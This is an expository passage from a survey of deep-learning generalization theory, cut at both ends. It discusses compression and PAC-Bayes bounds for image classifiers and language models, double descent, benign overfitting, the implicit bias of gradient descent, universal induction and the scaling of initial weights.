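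$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses the union bound, but allows each network $h$ its own failure probability, $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$. For a code of this kind, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. Apart from small logarithmic terms, the resulting bound is also the PAC-Bayes bound with prior $2^{-L(h)}$ and a posterior that puts all its weight on one network.

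Suppose a network compresses to 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits) and was trained on 1.2 million examples. Then $L(h)\ln 2$ is about 55,000. Dividing by 2.4 million and taking the square root gives a gap of about 0.15. If the compressed network gets 30% of its training examples wrong, its true error is at most about 45%. The original number of parameters doesn't enter the calculation.

Random labels can't produce such a result. Storing 1.2 million random labels from a thousand classes takes about 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, so for nearly every random labelling, no network that fits the labels has a description much shorter than that. At that length, the bound allows a gap of about 1.9 between training and test error, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1.

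### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this idea with standard compression tools. They took a MobileNet, an image classifier designed to be small, and set 67% of its parameters to zero. They rounded the remaining weights to a short list of values and added random noise to them. The noise reduced the effective size from 452 to 350 kilobytes, because a description doesn't have to specify digits that the noise would overwrite.

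With a training error of 35%, the square-root formula would give a bound above 100% at that size. A sharper inequality gave a bound of 96.5%, only slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing among a thousand classes. The pruned network's measured error was about 40%. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues estimated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kilobytes.

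In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) built compression into training. They wrote the parameters as $\theta=\theta_0+Pw$, where $\theta_0$ is the random start, $P$ is a fixed random matrix (not the prior), and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers than $\theta$. Only $w$ needs a detailed description, because a random seed reproduces $\theta_0$ and $P$. Their bounds on the error rate, in percent, were as follows.

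| Dataset | Error from guessing | Bound, prior fixed before any data | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds with a fixed prior are much tighter than earlier ones of that kind, but still far above the errors of ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the best network in the random-label experiment had a test error of about 11%. The bounds also apply only to the compressed networks, which can be much less accurate than ordinary ones. One of the ImageNet networks took up only about 46 kilobytes and had an error bound of about 94%. Those two figures imply that it misclassified roughly three quarters of its training images.

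### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, but the bounds above need one, and the tokens in a document are not independent.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the dependence by counting each document as one example. To cap the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so that every token has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$. With 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, the loss is at most about 19 bits, compared with about 16 for uniform guessing.

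Lotfi and colleagues used an extreme form of compression during training to obtain bounds better than guessing for models with more than 800 million parameters. Larger models got better bounds, and the researchers took this as evidence against the view that large models merely repeat their training text. But the models were compressed variants of GPT-2 that produce ungrammatical text, as several of them point out in a follow-up paper.

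That follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), counted tokens instead of documents as data points. This allowed much milder compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, whose weights were rounded to a few bits each.

A rough calculation shows why. At 2 bits per parameter the model still takes up 17.5 gigabytes, but the data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the bound is only about 0.2. Multiplying this by a loss range of 15 to 20 bits gives a gap of 3 or 4 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits for guessing uniformly among LLaMA's 32,000 tokens.

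However, the guarantee covers the network's performance only on the contexts in its training text, with the token after each context redrawn. It doesn't cover new contexts, which are what a user supplies. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that performance on the redrawn tokens is still informative, since most contexts allow many continuations. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this performance had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

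Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened this kind of bound and examined how it changes with size. For a model with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and $b$ bits per parameter, the gap is at most

$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+(\text{loss added by rounding}),\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2,$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss fluctuates from token to token around the value that the model's own probabilities imply. The term $\sqrt{2C}$ is the price of mixing in uniform guesses. If a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and data in the best way, $N/D$ stays near 1/20. With 3 bits per parameter and 50,000 tokens, $C$ is about 1/9 and the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

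The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, which is equivalent to choosing at random among 7 tokens. The guarantee is a loss of at most 3.8 nats, equivalent to choosing among 45. Guessing among all tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats. The actual gap between training loss and loss on new text is extremely small when a model goes through its training text only about once. The guarantee again covers a rounded and smoothed version of the model, on contexts from the training text.

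Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of language models, leaving out the largest because rounding it to 4 bits failed. The bound on the total loss and the training loss both improved with model size. In the bound on the gap, however, the two largest terms stayed constant because $N/D$ and $b$ were constant. Only $\Sigma$ and the rounding loss shrank, and they account for a fraction of a nat.

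A second argument gives a stronger dependence on size. In this argument, a sender transmits the training text to a recipient who starts with an identical untrained model. The sender encodes each token with the current model's probabilities, and then both sides train on it, so the recipient ends up with both the text and the trained model. This takes more bits than encoding the text with the final model, and the excess is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. This area limits how much information the model can contain. In the Pythia models it grew roughly as the square root of $N$, so the information per training token falls with size.

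At these sizes the resulting bounds were worse than those from counting bits. By extrapolation, estimating the model's information content would give better bounds than counting bits only at around 20 or 30 billion parameters. The argument also takes the shape of the loss curve as given, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the information content is low.

### Do the measures follow the error?

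A bound that is far too high might still rise and fall with the true error. Researchers have tested this by training many networks, changing one setting at a time, and checking whether the complexity measure in a bound moves in the same direction as the generalization gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures this way on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Some measures failed surprisingly, and others looked promising.

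*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticizes the use of averages in that study, since a measure can have a good average and still fail badly under particular conditions. It reports 1.6 million comparisons for 24 of these measures. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction under at least one set of conditions. Restricting the test to one dataset of house numbers and ignoring the worst tenth of conditions made some measures look quite reliable.

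Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, looked for changes in training that leave the error nearly the same but alter a generalization measure. One such measure is the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. When a standard image network was trained with stochastic gradient descent, its path norm started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. Switching to Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate barely changed the test error, but the path norm was near 0.1 and no longer changed in a consistent direction. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought the path norm back above 100,000, again with little change in test error.

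A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. Zhang and Louis also examined the components of the 2022 compression bounds. The description length hardly changed as the training set grew, and most of the bound was the compressed network's training error. They conclude that such a bound may reflect how good the compression is more than why the original network generalizes.

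Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should reflect the choice of optimizer when that choice changes the function a network learns. In their most telling example, however, the function stays the same. In some networks with normalization layers, two training schedules can produce exactly the same function at every step while the weights grow enormously under one of them. Any measure based on the size of the weights then differs by orders of magnitude between the two schedules, even though the networks generalize equally well.

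The impossibility theorem of Gastpar and colleagues is another reason not to expect a universal measure. It applies to a compression bound with a fixed code. Such a bound can be tight only when functions with short descriptions fit the data.

### Two general theories from 2026

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace description length with a property of the hidden layers. Collect the outputs of layer $l-1$ on all $n$ training inputs in a matrix $F_{l-1}$. If these outputs vary in only a few directions, the matrix has a low effective rank $r_{l-1}$, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all of the variation. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is then at most

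$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}},$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but if its inputs vary in only ten directions, it contributes 20,000 to the sum. With 50,000 examples, that layer alone gives 0.63. The unspecified constants therefore decide whether the result is vacuous.

The theorem covers fully connected networks, and its unconditional version depends partly on features measured over the unknown data distribution. A version that uses only the training sample also requires the important directions in the sample to match those in the distribution closely enough. Li and Xu leave verifying this condition as an open problem. In their experiments, the complexity fell as networks grew, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective rank near zero. These results support the choice of complexity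 measure, but they don't yet provide a guarantee for a particular network.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, track how a network's outputs on the training set change during training. Training reduces the error in some combinations of these outputs (the signal channel) and leaves it unchanged in others (the reservoir). They prove that error left in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. For squared loss, they also prove that the change in the test outputs is an exact linear function of the change in the training outputs, even when the hidden representations change a lot.

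These identities describe a training run that has already happened, so they hold without assumptions about the data but also don't imply that test error is low. If a network fits noisy labels exactly under squared loss, no error remains in the reservoir, so the noise must be in the signal channel. The argument that stochastic gradient descent suppresses the noise there relies on the stability assumption that exchanging training examples changes the relevant part of the gradient only by an amount of order $1/n$. This assumption contains much of what a theory of generalization would have to prove.

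The experiments mostly test a new training rule derived from the theory. The rule updates a parameter only when the examples in a batch agree sufficiently about the direction, and it estimates improvement by treating each example as a small test set for the others. On a small arithmetic task, a two-layer network trained with the rule reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples in 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. When Litman and Guo fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on partly corrupted preference data, its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results support the rule, but they are weak evidence about why ordinary training generalizes.

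### A bound compared with a test set

Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that a network's true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of its measured error on 10,000 held-out examples. This holds for a network of any size and requires no compression or added noise. The margin is smaller when errors are rare. For the networks of Dziugaite and Roy, 10,000 test images gave an upper limit on the true error half a point above the measured error, while the PAC-Bayes bounds, computed from 55,000 training images, were 13 to 19 points above it.

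A bound is useful as a certificate mainly when there are too few examples to set some aside for testing. Like a test on held-out examples, it gives no guarantee if the data distribution changes.

The bounds in the last column of the table of image bounds are tight but may explain little. To get them, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound from the rest. They often got the best bound by leaving the network almost unchanged after the first stage. The divergence was then close to zero, and the bound amounted to a held-out test on the remaining data. The guarantee is valid, but nearly all the learning took place before the prior was fixed, and the bound doesn't explain that learning.

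The looser bounds with a fixed prior are more useful as explanations, because they connect low error to a property of the network that experiments can alter. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together, compressed better than fully connected ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and had better bounds. Scrambling the pixels in every image removed both this advantage and the convolutional networks' advantage in generalization. Using the whole training set for each gradient step gave nearly the same bound as using random batches (75.3% and 74.7%), which suggests that the randomness of the batches isn't essential.

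In the 2022 image experiments, smaller networks got better bounds, although larger ones usually predict better. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues suspected that their compression method caused this, and the 2023 language-model results, which used a different method, did favour larger models. The theorem guarantees that a network with a short description and a low training error will do well on new data, but it does not explain why gradient descent, starting from millions of random numbers, ends up near such a network when the data are photographs or text.

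## Why a network that can fit noise still predicts well

Many parameter settings fit a large network's training data, and training usually finds one that also predicts new data well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) credits the definition to Tom Mitchell, who showed in 1980 that a learner without such a preference can't do better than memorize its examples. Researchers disagree about where a network's inductive bias comes from, and have looked for it in the size of the weights, the optimizer and the architecture.

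### Why data alone are not enough

Suppose there are four possible inputs and each has the label 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible functions. Once a learner has seen three of the labels, only two of the functions fit, and they disagree about the fourth input. If the learner treats all functions as equally plausible, it has learned nothing about the fourth label.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by counting. With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ observations, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and for each unseen input, equal numbers of these functions assign each label. Such results, known as no-free-lunch theorems, imply that any learner that beats guessing on some functions must do worse than guessing on others.

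In one example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and a learner has seen that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Both $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fit these observations, but the first gives $f(0)=0$ and the second gives $f(0)=9$. Most people would guess the first. About 288 quintillion functions fit in total, and equally many of them give each possible value of $f(0)$. The preference for $f(x)=x$ may be sensible, but it doesn't come from the three observations.

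It also cannot come only from experience with earlier problems, because the same count applies if we treat each earlier problem as one observation. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which every creature computes a fixed function and dies if it gets the day's input wrong. After three days, all the survivors have got three inputs right. If the original population was spread evenly over all functions, only one survivor in 19 will get a new input right on day four.

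### The smallest weights that fit

Linear regression is the simplest setting for calculating the effect of a particular bias. The label is $y=x^\top\beta+\text{noise}$, where $\beta$ is an unknown list of $p$ coefficients and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. With more coefficients than examples, infinitely many lists fit the training data exactly. Minimum-norm regression picks the list whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

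Gradient descent on the squared loss finds this solution by itself if it starts from zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients stay in the space those inputs span. The shortest exact fit is the only exact fit in that space.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated how well it predicts when $n$ and $p$ are both large and their ratio is $\gamma=p/n$. If the entries of each input are independent with variance 1, the expected squared error on a new input, not counting the noise in its own label, tends to

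$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1,\end{cases}$$

where $r^2$ is the sum of squares of the true coefficients. For $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$ this gives the following values.

| Parameters per example, $\gamma$ | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
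| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 99.00 | 99.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The error is infinite at $\gamma=1$ because the data determine a single exact fit, which needs huge coefficients in directions where the training inputs hardly vary in order to match the noise. When $\gamma>1$, there are many exact fits, and the smallest one spreads the noise thinly over many coefficients. But this solution lies in an $n$-dimensional part of a $p$-dimensional space, so it captures only a share $n/p$ of the signal.

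The formula also implies that adding data can increase the error. With 100 coefficients, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 91 lowers $\gamma$ from 2 to 1.1 and triples the error.

Unlike neural networks, which usually predict better as they get larger, this model predicts best at small $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows past about 1.8, its error rises towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Exact fitting also has no advantage here, since regression with a well-chosen penalty on large coefficients does better at every $\gamma$.

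Hastie and colleagues obtain the missing behaviour by changing the assumptions about the data. Suppose the $p$ entries of an input are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, and the label depends on those variables. Each additional entry then provides more information about them. For natural choices of the other settings, the error keeps falling as $\gamma$ grows beyond 1, and for very large models the best penalty is zero. Since the learning rule is the same as before, a preference for small weights can let large models predict well, but whether they do depends on how the data are structured.

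These models also use input features that are fixed in advance, whereas a network learns its own. They correspond closely to networks only in lazy training, where the hidden representations stay almost fixed. Hastie and colleagues warn that an exact fit could behave differently when the features are learned.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. This extends the curve in the table to models whose error is below its earlier minimum. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) called this double descent and made it widely known in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

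One experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits and a network whose first layer kept its random initial weights. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was useless, but with many more features the network beat the best small model. In another experiment, which trained both layers on 4,000 digits with ten outputs, the peak came near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons. Random forests, which average many decision trees, showed the same pattern.

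In the random-features experiment, the size of the weights was greatest at the peak and fell beyond it. Belkin and colleagues infer that a larger class of functions contains smoother ones that fit the data exactly, and that a preference for small weights selects them.

Nakkiran and colleagues published a prominent study of double descent in deep networks in 2020. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows double descent in an 18-layer image network as its layers widen. When the test error fell for the second time, the number of directions in parameter space along which the loss changes sharply also fell. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from 1989 onwards, before the phenomenon had its current name.

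The theory predicts where the peak will be for linear models, but it is much less reliable for real networks. Regularization can flatten the peak, and unreliable training of small networks can mask it. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion parameters, one for every combination of example and class. Yet Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3, which has fewer than 30 million parameters, to fit 95% of random ImageNet labels. Many language models have fewer parameters than training tokens and don't fit their training text exactly, so the second descent doesn't explain why they work.

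### When fitting noise does little harm

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy labels exactly and still predicting almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when minimum-norm regression achieves this. The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along the principal directions, and set aside the $k$ largest. The effective number of directions that share the rest is

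$$R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2},$$

which for equal variances is simply how many there are. Choose the smallest $k$ for which the remaining variance is at least a certain constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_k}\Big)$$

to the expected error. This is small if there are few strong directions and far more than $n$ weak ones. The total variance must also be small compared with $n\lambda_1$, because otherwise the weak directions distort the signal.

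For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten directions with variance 1, and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Then $k=10$ and $R_k$ is a million, so the bracket is $0.01+0.001$. Fitting the noise exactly therefore adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the expected test error.

The second term comes from the weak part of the inputs, which has a squared length of about 10. Adding $\sigma/10$ times a training example's weak part to the coefficients therefore corrects the output on that example by about $\sigma$. The weak part of a new input is almost perpendicular to that of the training example, with an inner product of about 0.01, so the correction changes the prediction for the new input by about $0.001\sigma$. A thousand such corrections with random signs add up to about $0.03\sigma$. Squaring this gives about $0.001\sigma^2$, the $n/R_k$ term.

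The conditions for benign overfitting are very restrictive when the number of dimensions is infinite and the distribution stays fixed. For variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve in a finite-dimensional space with many more dimensions than examples. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* gives similar conditions for other ways of measuring the size of the coefficients.

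Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks, even very wide ones in lazy training, because it assumes that each input is a linear mixture of independent components. Overfitting is also less harmless in real networks than in the theorem's setting. Test error rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues randomized more of the labels. The theorem shows that an exact fit can be harmless, but not how much it will harm a given network's predictions.

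### What gradient descent prefers

Classifiers are usually trained on a logarithmic loss, which stays above zero for any finite weights. If a linear classifier separates the two classes, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and the predicted class depends only on their direction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that under gradient descent this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

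An example's margin is the classifier's output times the label ($\pm1$). Once the margin is large, the example contributes roughly $e^{-\text{margin}}$ to the gradient. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2 when the weights have length 1. At length 10 the margins are 10 and 20, and the first example has about 22,000 times as much influence as the second. From then on, the examples closest to the boundary determine almost every change to the weights. The weights grow slowly because the gradient shrinks exponentially as they grow. Their length increases like the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling it requires squaring the number of steps.

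For linear models on separable data, gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin classifier. This lets us predict which classifier training will find, but not that it will have low test error. Gradient descent does the same when the labels are random but separable, and the resulting classifier is useless on new data. A wide margin helps only if examples on the same side of a wide gap are likely to have the same label.

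The preference also depends on the loss. With squared loss, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, as described above. For other combinations of loss and optimizer, researchers have derived preferences for low-rank matrices or for flat regions of the loss. Hastie and colleagues called the bias of gradient descent in networks with nonlinear layers a broadly open problem. Since networks generalize under many optimizers, some researchers suspect that the main cause of generalization is something other than the optimizer.

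### Networks chosen at random

To take the optimizer out of the explanation altogether, one can draw all the weights at random, check whether the network fits the training data, and repeat until it does. This procedure, called guess and check, favours a function only to the extent that many weight settings compute it. According to the volume hypothesis, it should still generalize well, because among the settings that fit the data, the good ones occupy far more volume than the bad ones. (Singular learning theory also studies volumes of this kind.)

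Such experiments have to be small. If each draw had a 50% chance of classifying each two-class example correctly, fitting 40 examples would take about a trillion draws.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that results on guess and check conflict. Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that it did about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein (2024) identified confounding factors in that set-up. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, because extra width helped only gradient descent. Extra depth hurt both methods, but Peleg and Hein treat this result with caution because it contradicts so much other evidence.

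Alexander and colleagues studied a problem simple enough for proofs, recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. The rows of a low-rank matrix are all combinations of a few patterns. The model is a product of matrices, $W_d\cdots W_1$, which is a network without an activation function, although some of their results allow one.

They proved that guess and check gets worse as the width grows, both for networks with no activation function and for those with an activation such as tanh that satisfies $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$. In the limit of infinite width, it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This happens without an activation function because each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of many random terms, so in the limit the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Measurements of some combinations of entries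 then give no information about the other combinations, as in the no-free-lunch situation.

Depth has the opposite effect from width. For linear networks with suitably normalized random weights, guess and check provably improves with depth until it is perfect. A product of many random matrices is dominated by a single direction, so deep networks are biased toward low rank even before training. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested. In this problem, then, gradient descent is needed for wide networks but not for very deep ones. The proofs don't show which case an image classifier or a language model resembles.

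### A small network inside a large one

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a positive result for ReLU networks of any depth. Buzaglo and colleagues had shown something similar in 2024 for weights that take only a finite list of values. Madhow and Wang consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are drawn uniformly from an interval $[-M,M]$, subject to fitting all $n$ training labels within a tolerance $\tau$. Their key assumption is that some smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, matches the true function to within $\tau/2$ on every possible input. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is off by more than $\tau$ is then at most of the order of

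$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof compares two volumes. The first is the volume of large networks that behave like the small one. One way to build such a network is to put the small network's neurons in each layer of the large one and give all the other neurons biases so negative that they always output zero. Weights that multiply these zeros can take any value. With $W=1{,}000$ and $w=10$, only about 1% of the million weights in a layer need to be controlled. Each controlled weight or bias reduces the volume by a factor of at most $q$, so these networks make up at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of the total.

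The second volume consists of networks that fit the training data but fail on more than a share $t$ of new inputs. A network with an error rate above $t$ gets all $n$ training examples right with probability at most $(1-t)^n\le e^{-tn}$, so the second volume, averaged over training sets, is at most $e^{-tn}$ of the total. Once $tn$ is well above $wWD\ln q$, this is negligible next to the first volume, and a random network that fits the training data almost certainly fails on at most a share $t$ of new inputs. The argument resembles the description-length bound, with volume in place of $2^{-L(h)}$.

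Suppose $W=1{,}000$, $D=10$, $w=10$ and $d=3$. The large network has roughly ten million weights and a VC dimension of the order of 100 million, while $wdWD$ is only 300,000. This much smaller figure allows for fewer examples than parameters. But with 50,000 examples the formula gives 6, which is vacuous even before the omitted factors. The bound also gets worse as $W$ or $D$ grows, so it limits how much extra size can hurt generalization but doesn't predict that larger networks will generalize better.

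Madhow and Wang also allow $m$ of the labels to be wrong. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the small network so that it fits the wrong labels too, and the bound becomes roughly $W(wD+m)d/n$. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, this is at least $W\epsilon$. For a width of 1,000, the bound is vacuous once at least one label in a thousand is wrong, whereas real networks still predict well with far more noise. Madhow and Wang cite experiments in which noise causes limited but lasting harm (tempered overfitting). Their bound is consistent with such harm but does not predict its size.

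Madhow and Wang's theorem doesn't contradict the width theorem of Alexander and colleagues. Its bound grows with $W$, which is compatible with failure at infinite width, and its trick of switching neurons off relies on the ReLU, which the width theorem doesn't cover. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody trains networks by their rule. For real data, their conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that a small network would explain the labels. The theorem doesn't prove this assumption, and whether it holds for photographs depends on the photographs themselves.

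### Does the older theory already explain this?

Wilson argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterized models are neither mysterious nor unique to neural networks. One demonstration uses a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power of $x$. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, but when the data have a simple pattern it uses mostly the low powers and predicts well. In a related test, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference among functions that rules none of them out, in contrast to a hard restriction on the hypothesis class.

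Wilson also repeated the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a classical method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. The Gaussian process fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and still predicted reasonably well, though its predictions got steadily worse as more labels were altered. PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds can account for this, but bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity can't.

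This account of the phenomena is convincing, but it doesn't explain why networks have a useful preference in the first place. Wilson answers that large networks favour compressible functions and that this preference strengthens with size, but describes why it strengthens as an open question. Wilson also holds, partly because of Chiang and colleagues' experiments, that good generalization doesn't require the biases of gradient descent. Peleg and Hein's experiments and the width theorem count against that. The bounds don't predict that a network will compress.

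Ebtekar and colleagues object that the older theory doesn't justify preferring any particular functions. In their example with numbers modulo 19, there are 361 functions of the form $a_1x+a_0$ and 361 of the form $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. Uniform convergence gives both classes the same guarantee, although most people would find the second contrived. More generally, adding a fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged. PAC-Bayes bounds have the same property, because transforming the prior and the posterior in the same way doesn't change the divergence between them. All these results limit the gap between training error and true error, but whether a favoured function also has a low training error depends on the problem.

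Their own proposal starts from Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all computer programs, giving a program of $L$ bits the weight $2^{-L}$. The average assigns any sequence at least $2^{-L}$ times the probability that any $L$-bit program assigns it, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that program's by at most $L$ bits. For a 10,000-bit program and a sequence of a million symbols, the excess is at most 0.01 bits per symbol.

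The length of a program depends on the programming language, so preferring short programs would, on its own, only replace one arbitrary choice with another. Ebtekar and colleagues address this by letting all programs use whatever information the learner already has, such as existing software and everything on the internet. They then prove that, up to a constant, a rival predictor's advantage is at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the learner lacks. A rival whose code contained next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write that program now. The preference for short programs is therefore justified by what learners can do, without assuming that the world is simple.

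The guarantee is only that no available method will do much better than universal induction, which may itself predict badly. The proof also depends on the logarithmic loss. If we count mistakes instead, there is a sequence on which universal induction gets every bit wrong, while at least one of two fixed strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time. The evidence that real networks come close to universal induction is preliminary, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. Part of it comes from networks that learned to approximate universal induction when trained on the output of random programs.

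Wilson therefore doesn't disagree with Ebtekar and colleagues about the theorems. Wilson explains why a network that fits its data and compresses well will generalize, and Ebtekar and colleagues explain why it is reasonable to bet on short programs. To conclude that a particular image classifier will have low test error, we would still need to know that its training finds functions that compress well and that the images have the right kind of structure.

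Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using universal induction as a baseline for judging a learning algorithm's mistakes. Image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If universal induction made the same mistake from the same training images, a better learning algorithm would not help, and the developers would have to supply more information. No computer can run this comparison exactly, because universal induction is not computable.

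## Theory of single layers and single training steps

Explaining why a trained network generalizes requires accounting for its whole training run. Some parts of that run are simple enough to calculate, such as how a signal's size changes as it passes through one layer of random weights, or when a step of gradient descent overshoots. The theory of these single layers and steps has produced some of the most reliable predictions about networks.

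### Choosing the random starting weights

A deep network multiplies its signal by a new set of weights at every layer, so even a small change in scale at each layer compounds. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) worked out how to prevent this in ReLU networks.

Take a neuron with $n$ inputs and no bias, whose random weights are independent with mean zero and variance $v$. Let $y_l$ be the value that a neuron in layer $l$ computes before applying the ReLU. It is a sum of $n$ products of a weight and an input, and because the weights are independent, its variance is $n\,v$ times the mean square of an input. Each input is the ReLU of a value $y_{l-1}$ from the layer before. That value is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the ReLU removes half of its mean square. Therefore

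$$\operatorname{Var}(y_l)=\tfrac12\,n\,v\,\operatorname{Var}(y_{l-1}).$$

The variance stays constant if $v=2/n$. If each layer multiplies the variance by 1.1 instead of 1, fifty layers multiply it by about 117. If each layer multiplies it by 0.9, fifty layers reduce it to about 0.5% of its original value. A similar calculation applies to gradients, which pass through the same weights in the opposite direction.

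Earlier practice was off by much more than 10%. Many developers drew all weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. He and colleagues calculated that in one ten-layer image network, this made the gradient about 17,000 times smaller by the time it reached the second layer. An earlier rule by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, $v=1/n$, ignores the activation function and so halves the variance at every ReLU layer.

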